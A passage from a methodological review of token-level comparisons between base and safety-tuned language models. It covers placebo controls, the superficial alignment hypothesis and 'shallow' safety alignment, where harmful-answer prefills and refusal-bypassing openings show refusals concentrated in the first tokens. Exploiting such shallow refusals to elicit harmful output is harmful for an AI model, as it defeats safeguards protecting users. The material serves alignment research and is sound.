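Like λ, this empirical null does not transfer directly to token comparisons, because training shifts nearly every token type. The adjusted score would only show whether a token type changed more than most others. Placebo runs provide a null that does not depend on most effects being zero. Let $x$ be the shift of a token type in the tuned model, and let $\bar{x}_0$ and $s_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of its shifts in $K$ placebo runs on the same texts. The test is

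$$t = \frac{x - \bar{x}_0}{s_0\sqrt{1 + 1/K}}$$

with $K - 1$ degrees of freedom. Here are two invented token types with four placebo runs:

| | "However" | "sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the tuned model, nats | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Standard error across prompts | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| z-score against zero | 17.5 | 18 |
| Shifts in the placebo runs | 0.20, 0.23, 0.26, 0.31 | −0.05, −0.01, 0.02, 0.04 |
| t against the placebos (p-value) | 1.9 (0.15) | 20.6 (0.0003) |

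The evidence for both shifts looks equally overwhelming when they are compared with zero. "However" is unremarkable compared with the placebos, because any further training raised it by about 0.25 nats. A minimum-effect test could use the same comparison by requiring the shift to exceed the placebo average by a margin fixed in advance.

Four placebo runs are still few. If "sorry" were the only real effect among 5,000 token types, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5% would require a p-value of 0.00001 or less, so 0.0003 would not pass. More runs would help, and so would using other token types to help estimate each one's variance, as gene expression studies do with genes. The test also assumes that alignment runs vary as much as placebo runs, which cannot be checked with a single tuned model.

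Researchers can also use placebos to check the entire analysis at once. They set one placebo run aside, treat it as the tuned model, and apply every step, including the choice of thresholds. Anything the analysis then flags is a false positive. Suppose it flags 300 token types for the tuned model and an average of 120 when each placebo is held out in turn. Training in general may then account for up to 40% of the 300. For a fair comparison, researchers should test the tuned model against the same number of placebos as each held-out run.

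The conclusion depends on what the placebo leaves out:

| Placebo | What a remaining difference can be attributed to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text in the same chat template | Learning to answer as an assistant, including its style |
| Preference pairs with a random half swapped | The preferences, as opposed to the text of the answers |
| Reinforcement learning with random rewards | The information in the rewards |
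| The same prompts with neutral answers | The particular behaviour that the answers teach |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used random rewards as a control. Reinforcement learning with real rewards cut the share of answers that ignored the required format from 24% to 2.5%, while the share stayed flat with random rewards, so they could attribute the improvement to the real rewards.

A placebo can also be too similar to the real training. If instruction tuning and its placebo both contain assistant answers that often use "However", subtracting the placebo removes a shift that the training caused. The result could still support the claim that safety content made the word more likely, but not the claim that instruction tuning had no effect on it.

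Placebos are practical for small models. Altaf's runs on instructions, Wikipedia and code each took between one and four hours on a single graphics card with 6 GB of memory. Outsiders cannot build a matched placebo for most released chat models, because the developers have not published the data, the amount of training or the settings. They can still train an unmatched placebo and see whether it produces the same list of tokens, but a difference between the lists could come from the amount of training as well as its content.

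## The 2023 comparison of base and chat models by token rank

In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of base and tuned models and concluded that alignment training mainly teaches a model the style of an AI assistant. Their study is the best-known token-level comparison, but it had no placebo. Other researchers still use their method, often with the same categories and cutoffs.

### Ranking the tuned model's words

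Lin and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts: 800 ordinary requests and 200 that were harmful or designed to provoke harmful answers. Each tuned model answered by greedy decoding, so every token in its answer was the one it ranked highest. At each position, Lin and colleagues gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, then looked up the base model's rank for the tuned model's next token.

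| Category | Base rank | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | Both models have the same top token |
| Marginal | 2 or 3 | The base model could easily have chosen the token |
| Shifted | above 3 | The base model was unlikely to choose the token |

All the models had about 7 billion parameters. Llama-2-Chat had gone through RLHF, while Vicuna (also built on Llama-2) and Mistral-Instruct had gone through supervised fine-tuning. For Llama-2 and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal, which leaves 7.8% shifted. For the three pairs, Lin and colleagues give the shifted share as 5–7% in one passage and 5–8% in another.

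In an answer about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the dog's size were at unshifted positions. The tokens that often shifted in all three pairs included "However", "cannot", "Here", "To", "Thank", "sorry" and "Rem", the first piece of "Remember". Lin and colleagues called these tokens stylistic, and they counted safety disclaimers as part of style. Some of the safety words may have shifted because Llama-2-Chat received a system prompt with safety instructions and the base model did not.

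The 2023 comparison led to four conclusions: alignment affects few positions, it mainly changes stylistic tokens, it matters more early in a response, and base models already know enough to follow instructions.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues presented their result as direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* had proposed earlier in 2023. The hypothesis holds that nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining, and that alignment teaches the model which of the formats it has already seen to use when answering users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model, and *LIMA* used only 1,000.

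A prompt should then be able to replace the training. To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three sample questions with answers in an assistant's style. They gave it to base models and had OpenAI's models grade the answers from 1 to 5 on six aspects, such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

| Average score | Base model, plain prompt | Base model, URIAL | Tuned model |
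|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the token ranks are, because it tests what the base model can write without a tuned model's answer to follow. However, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tried URIAL on more models, using a benchmark of two-turn conversations, with mixed results. Base models with URIAL did well on the first turn, but only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, which Lin and colleagues had also used, matched their tuned versions. On the second turn the base models did much worse, possibly because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation.

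In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) added rough hints about an answer's content to the examples in the prompt. The base models' answers were then as similar to the tuned models' answers as the tuned models' answers were to one another. Because the hints supplied some of the content, the experiment doesn't show that a base model would have chosen the same content unaided.

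Critics point to tasks on which more training keeps helping. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that task performance rises as a power law of the amount of fine-tuning data, most predictably in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) summarises this line of work as showing that about 100 examples are enough for format and style, while reasoning continues to improve with more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the early studies showed that superficial methods can achieve some degree of alignment but did not measure how much of alignment is superficial.

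Part of the disagreement comes from undefined words such as "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition based on program length. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with access to the model:

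$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so the definition covers all the usual arguments for the hypothesis. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that are complex without a pretrained model need only a short program with one. Nobody can calculate the exact minimum length, but any working program gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found programs as small as 151 kilobytes that performed well on some tasks. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, but they found that post-training shortened the required program by several orders of magnitude. Post-training therefore makes abilities that may come from pretraining far easier to use.

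The share of shifted positions doesn't measure complexity in this sense. A one-line instruction to answer in French would shift most positions in a response, although it contains very little information. A model that had learned thousands of new names might shift only at the first token of each name.

### Later uses of the three categories

In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) used the categories to study continual pretraining, which trains an existing model on more text from one field. They compared ordinary training of all the weights with their own method, which adds new layers and trains only those. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. Both methods used reasoning problems that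 the researchers had generated from programming puzzles.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, from Lin and colleagues | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Medical text, all weights | 75.59% | 18.80% | 5.61% |
| Medical text, ADEPT | 88.78% | 9.04% | 2.18% |
| Mathematical text, all weights | 85.45% | 10.18% | 4.37% |
| Mathematical text, ADEPT | 91.51% | 7.25% | 1.24% |
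| Reasoning problems, supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Reasoning problems, GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Ordinary training on medical text shifted 5.61% of positions, within the range Lin and colleagues reported for alignment. If such a small share showed that alignment is superficial, it would also show that learning medicine is superficial. The medical run isn't a matched control, since it used a different model and different prompts, and its data included some instructions and exam questions. But its result makes it hard to treat a shifted share of 5–8% as specific to alignment.

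The kinds of words that shifted are more informative than the share, but the word clouds show them poorly. *ADEPT* sizes each word by its base rank divided by its rank in the trained model. The reference text is the trained model's greedy output, so the trained model's rank is always 1 and the size equals the base rank. A token that jumped from 5,000th place once can look more important than one that moved from fifth place a hundred times.

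The categories also depend on greedy decoding. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) applies the same cutoff of 3 to reasoning responses from models trained by reinforcement learning. If a model samples such a response, it will sometimes pick its own fourth-ranked token, so even comparing the model with itself would show shifted positions. Researchers who use sampled text should report that self-comparison as part of the noise floor.

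*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) measured how much ranks changed instead of sorting positions into categories. Training on mathematics changed ranks less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, as in the GRPO comparison. In both cases, each trained model wrote its own reference text, so part of the difference could come from the texts.

### A threshold that moves with the base model's uncertainty

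Base rank works like a threshold whose height varies from position to position. Suppose that the base model gives its top token a probability of $p_1$ and its fourth token $p_4$. For the fourth token to become the tuned model's top choice, training must multiply its odds relative to the old top token by at least $p_1/p_4$. The second, third and fourth tokens together have a probability of at most $1 - p_1$, so $p_4$ is at most a third of that. This gives the smallest change that can move a position into each category:

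| Base probability of the top token | Smallest change in relative odds to leave "unshifted" | Smallest change to count as "shifted" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | almost none | 1.3-fold |
| 0.50 | almost none | 3-fold |
| 0.90 | 9-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.99 | 99-fold | 297-fold |

A shifted position is evidence of a large change if the base model gave its top token a probability of 0.90, but a slight change may have been enough if that probability was 0.30. Comparing ranks can also miss large changes. *Sparse but Critical* reports that, at positions with a high Jensen-Shannon divergence, most of the tokens favoured after reinforcement learning had already ranked high in the base model.

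*Nudging* measured how closely the categories follow the base model's uncertainty. On school mathematics problems, Llama-2-70B and its chat version had different top tokens more than 90% of the time when the base model's top probability was below 0.1. Positions where that probability was below 0.5 made up only 11% of all positions but included over 80% of the shifted ones.

*Nudging* attributes base models' uncertainty where an aligned answer would use an assistant's phrases to their never having seen alignment data. The table above suggests a simpler explanation, that almost any training would reorder the leading tokens at those positions. Both could be true, and a placebo fine-tune would help to separate them.

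One of Lin and colleagues' examples shows how easily a near-tie can change category. In an answer about the creators of Superman, the tuned model followed "two American comic book" with "artists".

| Next token | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "artists" | 13.19% | 48.35% |
| "writers" | 58.21% | 45.42% |

"Artists" was the base model's third choice, so the position counts as marginal. If the tuned model's probabilities for "artists" and "writers" had been swapped, a change of less than three percentage points each, its top token would have been "writers" and the position would have counted as unshifted. The KL divergence would have fallen only from about 0.44 to 0.40 nats. Training had an effect at this position, but whether the position is included in the count depends on a small difference between two of the tuned model's probabilities.

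Lin and colleagues did not report how many positions were near-ties, or how many changed category between two runs of the same recipe. Their sample of prompts is large enough to make sampling error a minor concern. If the unshifted share had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across prompts, its average over 1,000 prompts would have a standard error of 0.3 points.

### Why a few positions can matter a great deal

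Even a small share of changed tokens can produce a very different response. If the two models agree on the top token 77.7% of the time, and positions are treated as independent for simplicity, the chance that they agree on ten tokens in a row is 0.777¹⁰, or about 8%. Under greedy decoding, the base model would usually diverge from the tuned model's answer within the first few words. It agrees at later positions only because the method gives it the tuned model's preceding tokens at every step.

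*Nudging* directly tested the effect of a few tokens. A large base model wrote the answer, and a small tuned model supplied the next word whenever the base model's top probability fell below a cutoff of 0.3 or 0.4. The tuned model supplied about 10% of the tokens.

| Average score on 11 benchmarks | Large base model alone | Small tuned model alone | Combined | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
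| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

These gains are compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis, since much of the ability was evidently in the large base model and the inserted words helped it answer the question or reason step by step. But the gains also show that we can't conclude training had little effect just because it changed few positions.

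The GRPO comparison is further evidence that the share of shifted positions is a poor guide to how much a model's abilities have changed. With Qwen3-4B, Zhang and colleagues raised the average mathematics score from 64.2 to 65.0 by supervised fine-tuning and to 69.0 by GRPO. In their token analysis, supervised fine-tuning shifted 5.5% of positions and GRPO only 0.2%.

### Testing whether the shifted words are stylistic

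Lin and colleagues based their claim about style mainly on lists of frequently shifted tokens. Common tokens can top such a list because they are common. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) shows this in a related setting, where the prompt changed instead of the model. "The" was the most frequent token among those with large increases in probability, whether the added prompt was positive or negative. The 100 tokens most often found among the increases and the 100 most often found among the decreases had 80 tokens in common under the positive prompt and 72 under the negative prompt.

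Geneticists have the same problem when they want to know whether, for example, immune genes are over-represented on a list of changed genes. They use enrichment analysis, which compares the share of immune genes on the list with their share among all the genes measured. For tokens, the equivalent is to divide the share of a token's uses that shifted by the share of all positions that shifted. If $k$ of a token's $n$ uses shifted, and $K$ of all $N$ positions did, then

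$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{k/n}{K/N}$$

Suppose that a corpus has 200,000 positions and that 12,000 of them, or 6%, shifted.

| Token type | Uses | Shifted uses | Expected at 6% | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 8,000 | 400 | 480 | 0.83 |
| "However" | 500 | 200 | 30 | 6.7 |

The comma comes first in a list ranked by number of shifted uses, with twice as many as "However". But the comma shifted at a lower rate than the average token, while "However" shifted at almost seven times the average rate.

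The usual significance test asks how often a random draw of $n$ positions would contain at least $k$ shifted ones:

$$p = \sum_{x=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

For "However", the expected count is 30 with a standard deviation of about 5, so 200 is far more than chance would produce. But the formula wrongly treats positions as independent. A safer method is to resample whole prompts, recalculate the enrichment each time, and then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across all the token types tested.

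Researchers can test a whole class of words in the same way. Suppose that stylistic words account for 10,000 of the 200,000 positions and that 2,400 of those positions shifted. That is 24%, four times the overall rate of 6%. But the other 9,600 shifted positions, 80% of the total, are not stylistic. To conclude that alignment "mainly" concerns style, researchers would also need to find that stylistic words make up most of the shifted positions. They also have to finish the list of stylistic words before seeing the results. Otherwise they might classify words such as "To" and "Here" as stylistic because those words shifted.

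In gene studies, the comparison group should contain only genes that the experiment could have detected, because others had no chance of being on the list. For tokens, a fair comparison group would contain positions where the base model was about as uncertain as at the positions being tested. If the proportions from *Nudging* applied to the invented corpus, about 9,600 (44%) of the 22,000 positions with a top probability below 0.5 would be shifted. If all 500 uses of "However" were at such positions, we would expect about 218 of them to shift, slightly more than the observed 200.

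Adjusting for the base model's uncertainty could eliminate the sevenfold enrichment, but it may also overcorrect. If the base model is uncertain before "However" because it has not learned to write like an assistant, the adjustment removes part of the effect under study. Reporting the enrichment with and without the adjustment would show how much the result depends on it.

Even a careful enrichment analysis of this kind would cover only words the tuned model chose. Words that training suppressed are missing from the tuned model's answers, so finding them requires the same analysis on text the base model wrote.

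### Which of the four conclusions survive

The finding that the two models usually share a top token holds for these models on text the tuned one generated greedily. Later comparisons with other models and kinds of training found agreement at 76% to 95% of positions. But it doesn't follow that alignment has little effect.

The claim about style is plausible but untested. "However" and "cannot" shifted often in all three pairs, which supports the claim, although two of the pairs share a base model. Without the number of times each word occurred, nobody can tell whether stylistic words shifted more than others at comparable positions. The claim that early tokens matter more needs separate evidence, because differences between the prompts are also most likely to have an effect at the start of a response.

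The prompting experiments give stronger evidence than the token ranks that base models already have the necessary knowledge. Counting unshifted positions overstates how much knowledge the models share, because tokenizers split names into pieces. In the Superman answer, "Siegel" is two tokens and "1938" is four. Given the first piece of a name, almost any competent model can predict the rest, so a single choice can add several unshifted positions.

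Alignment training can also change which facts a model states. When Lin and colleagues asked whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name, the Mistral base model with the URIAL prompt correctly answered "Yes", while Mistral-Instruct answered "No". The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the model forget the fact. The two answers differ by only one token, and the method would count that position as marginal if "No" was the base model's second choice.

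## Where safety training acts along a response

Using mostly ordinary requests as prompts, Lin and colleagues found that their base and tuned models differed most at the start of an answer and became more alike as it went on. Qi, Panda and colleagues made a similar measurement on harmful requests in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They concluded that safety training changes a model mainly over its first few output tokens, and called this shallow safety alignment.

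### A curve measured on harmful answers

Qi and colleagues collected a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful instructions from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused such requests. They ran these answers through Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and the chat versions of both, and averaged the KL divergence between each base model and its chat version at each token position. For both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They inferred that most of the KL divergence produced by safety training occurs in those first few tokens.

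The reference text limits that inference, because the tuned models would almost never have written the answers on which they were compared. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the same instructions, and the chat version of Gemma opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. The curve therefore shows that once a harmful answer is under way, the tuned model continues it much as the base model would. It doesn't show how the effect of training is spread over the responses the tuned model actually gives, because under the chain rule, KL values can be treated as shares of a total only on text that the tuned model sampled.

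In another experiment, which gives more direct evidence, Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with a few words of refusal, let the models continue, and had GPT-4 judge the results.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

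Training that changed only the opening words could thus produce most of the refusals, though the actual training may have changed more than those words.

### Why later tokens might move little

Qi and colleagues' explanation is that training rarely covers responses that begin harmfully and then refuse. People who write example answers don't write such responses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse at once hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets no penalty for what would follow one. When the researchers added training examples that turn from a harmful opening to a refusal, the divergence rose at later positions too, so training can affect those positions if its examples cover them.

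Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation that applies even to the text the model does produce. Suppose a function scores every complete response for harm, from 0 to 1, and let $h_t$ be the expected score given the first $t$ tokens. Each new token moves this expectation. Young defines the harm information of a position as the average squared move:

$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\left[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2\right]$$

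The variance that each token position accounts for adds up, over the whole response, to the total variance of the harm score. Suppose a model starts 90% of its responses with "I" and 10% with "Sure", and that 2% of the "I" responses and 95% of the "Sure" responses are harmful. The total variance is 0.100, and the first token accounts for 0.078 of it, or 78%.

Position $t$ contributes the following to the gradient of expected harm, the direction in which training adjusts the weights $\theta$:

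$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The covariance is taken over the possible tokens at that position. If the expected harm $h_t$ is the same for all of them, the covariance is zero. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which this is always true. For training that also penalises divergence from the base model, as RLHF usually does, the derivation gives a KL divergence at each position of at most order $\lambda^2 I_t$, where $\lambda$ is a small weight on harm.

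This result covers less than the paper's title suggests. It sets only an upper limit, so a position with high harm information can still move little. The derivation also assumes that each position has its own parameters, but a real model uses the same weights at every position, so a change made for the first token can also affect the fiftieth. Young's divergence is an average over the tuned model's own responses, while Qi and colleagues measured theirs on harmful answers from another model, so the theorem can't strictly explain their curve.

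One training method comes close to meeting Young's conditions by design. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision such as REFUSE or COMPLY, and then the reply. In one version, the reward depends only on whether the decision is correct and some reply follows it. The wording of the reply can't affect the reward, so the theorem predicts almost no average signal from those tokens. Using a per-token KL analysis, Ma and colleagues found that the effect of training was concentrated in the deliberation before the reply, as predicted. But the deliberation also comes first, so separating the effect of deciding from the effect of being early would require a format with the decision later in the response.

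In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that after a few words of refusal, the base model can already predict the rest, so it learns little from training on the later words. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the correct token's logit has magnitude $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives that token, so at $p = 0.99$ the magnitude is only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model is nearly certain at all later positions, those positions contribute little to the gradient, both in supervised fine-tuning and in direct preference optimisation.

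They also checked the premise on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the next token rose sharply after the initial positions, then levelled off far from certainty. Lyu and colleagues remark that probabilities around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, and they present the data as support for a weaker version of the assumption. But at an average probability of 0.5, the average push is still 0.5. If the first five tokens of a 200-token refusal each had a probability of 0.1 and the rest 0.5, the early pushes would add up to 4.5 and the later ones to 97.5. Pushes in different directions partly cancel, so these sums don't show which group has the larger net effect, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

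### An early peak without safety training

The base model's confidence may also be a more mundane reason for the decline. The same change in a token's odds produces a much larger divergence where the model is uncertain. If training halves the odds of a token, the KL divergence is 0.057 nats when the token's starting probability was 0.5, but only 0.004 nats, about a fifteenth as much, when it was 0.99. Base models are least certain at the start of an answer, so a curve of KL against position would tend to fall after almost any training. Unfamiliar chat-template markers can add to the peak.

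*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an early peak in divergence requires a change in the weights, although the experiment was run for another purpose. It compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy of itself that received an additional safety instruction, along 500 responses that the model had written to harmful prompts. The divergence spiked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after position 30. The two copies had identical weights, so a curve of this shape is not enough to show that training changed the weights. Because the added instruction was about safety, the result doesn't show whether an unrelated instruction would produce the same curve.

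*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) plots the differences between the base and tuned model at about 20 positions, both for harmful prompts with openings designed to get past a refusal and for ordinary instructions. The differences decline in both groups, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding and makes it hard to attribute the decline to safety training in particular. None of these studies includes a placebo fine-tune for comparison.

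### How low is the tail?

Bach and colleagues describe the later positions as nearly unchanged, but in their plot for Llama 3.1 8B on harmful prompts, the divergence falls from about 1.8 to about 0.5. If the unit is the nat, 0.5 is not small. The invented example at the start has the same divergence at Position 2, where the chance of drawing the second token rose from 6% to 40%.

Divergence can be highest at the first few positions even when they account for a small share of the total over the response. Suppose it were 1.8 nats at each of the first five positions and 0.5 at each of the other 195. The first five would contribute 9 of the 106.5 nats, or about 8%. A falling curve therefore supports the claim that later positions change less than early ones, but not the claim that most of the change is at the start.

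Some training produces no such decline. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with rewards for both the reasoning and the final answer. The tuned model's divergence from the base model stayed high on safety prompts and was low on general prompts. Young's account would predict this, because a harmful remark late in the reasoning still lowers the reward. But the training began with a supervised stage that taught a fixed pattern of safety reasoning, which could also raise the divergence throughout. Sun and colleagues also describe the curves without giving values.

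Their curve can also rise or fall because the set of responses being averaged changes. As they state in its definition, the average at position $k$ includes only responses with at least $k$ tokens. Suppose half the responses are 20-token refusals with a divergence of 0.1 nats at every position, and the other half are long answers with 0.5. The curve stays at 0.3 through position 20 and jumps to 0.5 at position 21, although the divergence is constant within every response. If the short responses diverged more than the long ones, the curve would fall instead. Plotting the number of responses at each position beneath the curve makes the problem visible, and separate curves for short and long responses largely remove it.

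Expressing position as a percentage of the response keeps shorter responses from dropping out at later positions, but it blurs effects at the opening. If training changes exactly the first five tokens, those are all the tokens in the first tenth of a 50-token response, but only five of the 50 tokens in the first tenth of a 500-token one. The average shift in that tenth would be ten times lower for the longer response. A closing disclaimer, however, lines up at 100% on the relative scale but is scattered over hundreds of positions on the absolute one. Reporting only one scale therefore partly determines which kind of effect stands out.

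Neighbouring points on any such curve also tend to have similar errors. If the errors at adjacent positions have a correlation of 0.8, and this correlation decays geometrically with distance, the average of 20 consecutive positions is about as precise as the average of three independent ones.

### Position, token type and "safety tokens"

Position and wording are entangled. "Sure" and "Here" mostly occur at the start of an answer, where the divergence is high for every token, so a list of tokens with high divergence may only be a list of opening words. Fu and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the average KL divergence of each token type into a position baseline and a token-specific excess. In its simplest form, with $b(t)$ for the average divergence at position $t$ over all responses and $n_v$ for the number of times token $v$ occurs, the excess is

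$$\text{excess}(v) = \frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{\text{occurrences of } v}\big(\mathrm{KL}_t - b(t)\big)$$

The excess was larger than the baseline for the ten tokens with the highest divergence, which included "Here", "Sure", "Certainly" and formatting marks such as a double asterisk. This analysis is better than a word cloud, and other token studies could easily adopt it.

Including a common opening token in the baseline shrinks that token's measured excess divergence. If "Sure" opens 60% of responses with a divergence of 3.0 nats and all other openings average 1.0, the baseline is 2.2 and the excess for "Sure" is 0.8. Calculating the baseline from the other opening tokens alone gives an excess of 2.0.

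A token's excess KL divergence describes the positions where the token occurs, not how training changed the token's own probability. The KL divergence at a position depends on the prefix, not on the token that the model then draws. At position 1 the prefix is just the prompt, so the divergence is the same whether the model goes on to write "Sure" or "No". "Sure" can have an excess there only because it tends to follow prompts on which the two distributions differ more. To measure the change in the token's own probability, researchers need its log-probability difference.

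Fu and colleagues also introduced a selection bias, known as the winner's curse, by picking the top ten token types and measuring them on the same 500 responses. If 200 token types had no true excess, and each occurred 15 times with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats between occurrences, the largest observed excess would be about 1.1 nats by chance alone.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, used such a list in training. Their method, PACT, tries to keep a model safe during later fine-tuning by holding its probabilities for 50 "safety tokens" close to their original values. To find these tokens, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions. At each position in the answers, they subtracted the base model's probability for every vocabulary item from the tuned model's, then averaged the differences over all positions and answers. The top ten were "I", "'m",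 the comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

The comma and "or" probably rank high because they are common. Every token's average is taken over the same number of positions, so ranking by the average is the same as ranking by the sum. A comma whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 at a tenth of all positions scores 0.01, while a refusal word that goes from almost 0 to 0.9 at one position in 200 scores 0.0045.

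Wang and colleagues tested the list on prompts from a different dataset. In Qwen2.5-7B, they either raised the scores of all 50 tokens on the list or blocked them entirely, and they did the same with random tokens.

| Share of harmful answers | 50 safety tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Scores raised | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Tokens blocked | 41.5% | 34.0% |

The first intervention clearly works, but it is drastic. Adding 5 to a token's score multiplies its odds by 148, which on its own would raise a 5% chance of opening with "I" to 89%. The same boost would raise a random word piece from a one-in-a-million chance to only about 0.015%. Tokens that are equally common in answers but unrelated to refusals would have been a fairer control than random word pieces. The effect of blocking is less certain. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests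 200 prompts. With 200, the rise from 33.5% to 41.5% has a p-value of about 0.10, assuming the two sets of answers are independent.

This experiment shows that the 50 tokens as a group can affect refusals. It doesn't show that each token contributes, since "I" and "cannot" might produce the whole effect. Wang and colleagues did not derive the list again from a second set of prompts to check how many of the same tokens would appear. In their training experiments, safety stayed fairly stable as the list grew from 50 tokens to 1,600, so 50 is not a special cutoff.

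Bach and colleagues look at the opposite kind of token, one that the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does. They call these tokens "base-favored" and interpret them as signs that safety training remained incomplete. At the first few positions, they counted about 45 on harmful prompts and 30 on ordinary ones. From position 15 onward, the counts were 35 and 25.

The definition of base-favored tokens doesn't fit their interpretation as signs of incomplete learning. Probabilities add up to 1, so wherever training raises the probability of some tokens, it must lower that of others, which are then base-favored by definition. If training cut the probability of "Sure" from 60% to 1%, "Sure" would count as a sign of incomplete learning, even though the training was meant to make it less likely. Only identical distributions have no base-favored tokens. The most frequent base-favored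 tokens were an end-of-text marker, brackets, line breaks and quotation marks, which may reflect the difference between web text and chat. Bach and colleagues state that they compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a tuned model from the previous release, so part of the difference may come from the change of version.

Bach and colleagues found that suppressing tokens the base model favors while the model writes makes it much safer after a harmful opening. As with PACT, this shows that intervening on these tokens has an effect, but it isn't evidence that earlier training left them untouched.

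### Testing a stretch of positions

Since neighbouring positions move together, it makes sense to test whole stretches. Geneticists do this for DNA methylation, a chemical mark that cells attach to DNA at many sites and that is often similar at adjacent sites. In 2012, Andrew Jaffe and colleagues described bump hunting, a method that estimates the difference between two groups at every site, smooths the estimates along the genome and picks out the stretches where the smoothed curve exceeds a threshold. It then compares these bumps with those that appear when there is no real difference, for example after shuffling the group labels.

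Smoothing suits gradual changes better than the start of a response. Suppose the shift is 3.0 nats at the first position and 0.1 everywhere else. A centered five-position moving average, cut off at the start of the response, gives 1.07, 0.83 and 0.68 at the first three positions. All three exceed a threshold of 0.5, although only the first did before smoothing.

Eric Maris and Robert Oostenveld had proposed a related test for brain recordings in 2007, the cluster-based permutation test, which requires no smoothing. A token version could ask whether safety training produces more divergence than a placebo fine-tune:

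- For each response, subtract the placebo's divergence from the tuned model's at every position, with both measured against the base model.
- Calculate a t-value for each position across prompts, join neighbouring positions with t-values above a threshold such as 2, and add up the t-values in each cluster.
- Flip the sign of the whole difference curve for a random half or so of the responses, find the largest cluster again, and repeat this many times.

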